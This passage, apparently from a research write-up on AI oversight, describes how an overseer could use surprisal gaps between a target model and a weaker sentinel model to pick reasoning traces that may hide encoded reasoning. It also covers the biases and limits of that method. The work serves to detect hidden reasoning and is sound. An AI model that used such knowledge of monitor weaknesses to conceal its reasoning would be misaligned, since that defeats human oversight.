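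Selecting traces by surprisal also creates a bias. The highest scores tend to come from subjects that small models handle poorly, and a weak sentinel will struggle with those subjects too. The selected traces could then show a large gap even if nothing is hidden in them. Comparing them with lower-scoring traces of similar difficulty on the same subject would help show whether the gap comes from a code or from the sentinel's weakness in that subject.

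The overseer could narrow the selection further before running the full test with a stronger sentinel. It would cut each selected trace off before its answer, then measure both models' surprisal about that answer with and without the trace. Suppose the trace lowers the target's surprisal by 4.8 bits, from 5 to 0.2, but lowers the predictor's by only 0.5 bits, from 6 to 5.5. That trace would be a good candidate for the full test. Differences in style make these comparisons too unreliable to decide whether a trace contains hidden reasoning, but they may be good enough for choosing which traces to test next.

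In ordinary use, the correct answer may be unknown. The overseer could use the target's own answer instead, as Sullivan and Koller did in their legibility tests.

For traces with unusually low surprisal, such as those full of stock phrases, necessity and substantivity are better follow-up measures than the gap because they test whether the target needed the text at all.
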